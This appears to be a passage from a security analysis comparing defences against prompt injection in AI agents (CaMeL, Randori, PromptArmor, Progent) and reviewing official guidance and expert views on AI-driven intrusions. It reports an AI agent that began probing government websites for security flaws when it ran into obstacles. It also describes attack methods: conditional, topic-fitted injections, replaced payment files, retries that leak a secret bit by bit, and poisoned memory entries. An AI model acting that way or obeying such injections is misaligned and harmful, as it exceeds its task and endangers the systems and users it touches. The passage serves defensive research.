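*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports early results in which CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while agents completed about as many tasks as before. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they reran CaMeL on the banking tests with and without its policies. The attack counts below include only completed runs.

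| Model | Policies | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 71% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

Even without policies, separating the two models stopped nearly every attack. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The benchmark probably understates the policies' benefit, because its attacks don't adapt to CaMeL. A real attacker who knew that the plan was protected would probably target the data, which the policies help protect.

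Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which completed between 65% and 75% of tasks with its checks on and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish the real instructions from the fake ones, because the user asked the agent to trust the file. An agent that relies on tracking alone can block the attack only by refusing the task.

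CaMeL's tracking also has gaps, one of which becomes more serious with repetition. Whether a policy blocks a program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. CaMeL then retries the task in a part of the system where it doesn't track data, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one fact at a time. The attack requires a program with the right kind of gap, which would be hard for an attacker to arrange because the privileged model works from the user's request.

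Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested CaMeL on harder injections. They started with 40 AgentDojo cases in which every attack had failed against GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, even without extra defences. They rewrote the cases so that each injection fitted the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action instead of the choice of tool. These attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time (once) with CaMeL. But the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

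PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injections, let 7.5% of the same attacks succeed while the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The filter is probably the better choice for an agent that can't do much harm. But the comparison makes it look better than it is for an agent that can move large sums, because an attacker could use an optimiser to find injections that the filter misses.

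Chang and colleagues note that an agent may save a malicious rule from an untrusted email to memory and later retrieve it as trusted guidance. Defences that track data therefore also need to control what enters memory.

Other criticisms concern how practical CaMeL is. Its planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, though *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats documenting these formats as a modest, one-time job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it hard to check a program's data flows before running it.

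*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL on agents that use a command line, and the control made little difference to the attack success rate. Another control, Progent, reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models whose usefulness was measured. Both controls were adaptations, so the results don't necessarily apply to the full systems. A command line is also a hard case because it is a single tool that can do almost anything, so permission to use it rules out very little.

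### What official guidance assumes

Government and industry guidance also favours fixed limits, though often for reasons other than the attacker's speed. CISA and its partner agencies named agents gaining too much access, unforeseen behaviour and unclear accountability as risks in their joint guidance of May 2026. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage advising organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency because agents may behave unexpectedly. This advice also helps against fast attacks, because reversible actions do less lasting harm when nobody stops them in time.

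NIST's case for testing models depends more on the attacker's limits, since it partly assumes that attackers can put in little effort. The least-privilege question in NIST's draft on agent identity and the identity abuse on OWASP's list are problems however fast the attacker works.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers attacks on agents and mistakes by agents, but not attackers who use agents to expand their own operations. A company can face both problems at once when an attacker uses an agent to search for an injection that works on the company's own agent. The brief recommends combining filters with fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, because fixed limits alone may make an agent less useful than its users need.

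OpenAI is the most explicit about speed. It advises organisations to plan for attackers who find weaknesses faster, pursue several routes at once and combine flaws across different systems. It doesn't specify how many minutes or attempts to plan for, so each company has to choose its own limits. The Sysdig case suggests a limit of less than six minutes from when a thief starts using a stolen cloud key.

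### Do companies need to redesign their defences?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion a "critical shift in the security landscape" and wants companies to upgrade their controls urgently. It thinks they should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by human attention. OpenAI had a reason to stress the attack's novelty, since this partly excuses the failure of its own safeguards.

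Other experts are less convinced that much has changed. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, quotes Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor who helped investigate agents that had targeted government websites. Cable calls those hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary" and argues that AI models mostly exploit kinds of flaws that defenders have understood for decades. But he is concerned that the hacks happened at all. One agent, looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, began testing for security flaws when it ran into obstacles.

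Andy Piazza of Unit 42 doesn't think AI-assisted attacks require companies to redesign their defences yet, because attackers still use established techniques. But he warns that companies relying mainly on detection and response may struggle if attacks become faster or more numerous, and he recommends more emphasis on prevention. His colleague Richard Emerson expects fully autonomous attacks to outpace human defenders eventually.

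Some of this disagreement comes from looking at different cases. Many of the recent cases Sabin describes involved public websites and databases, while OpenAI's agents found new software flaws and gained administrator access to another company's systems. The two sides recommend similar remedies. Sabin recommends closing exposed services, replacing leaked credentials, fixing known flaws and limiting access. OpenAI agrees that groups of agents don't fundamentally change how intrusions work, and considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication as important as ever.

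Automation mainly changes how thoroughly a company has to apply these basics. Suppose a company has 200 internal systems, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious configuration mistake. An attacker with time to check ten systems has about a 10% chance of finding a mistake, while a program that checks all 200 has an 87% chance. The mistakes and their fixes are the same, but the company can no longer count on most mistakes going unnoticed.

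OpenAI recommends that companies use their own attacking agents to test continuously whether their most important limits still hold, so that they find such mistakes before attackers do. A single audit isn't enough, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a new gap.
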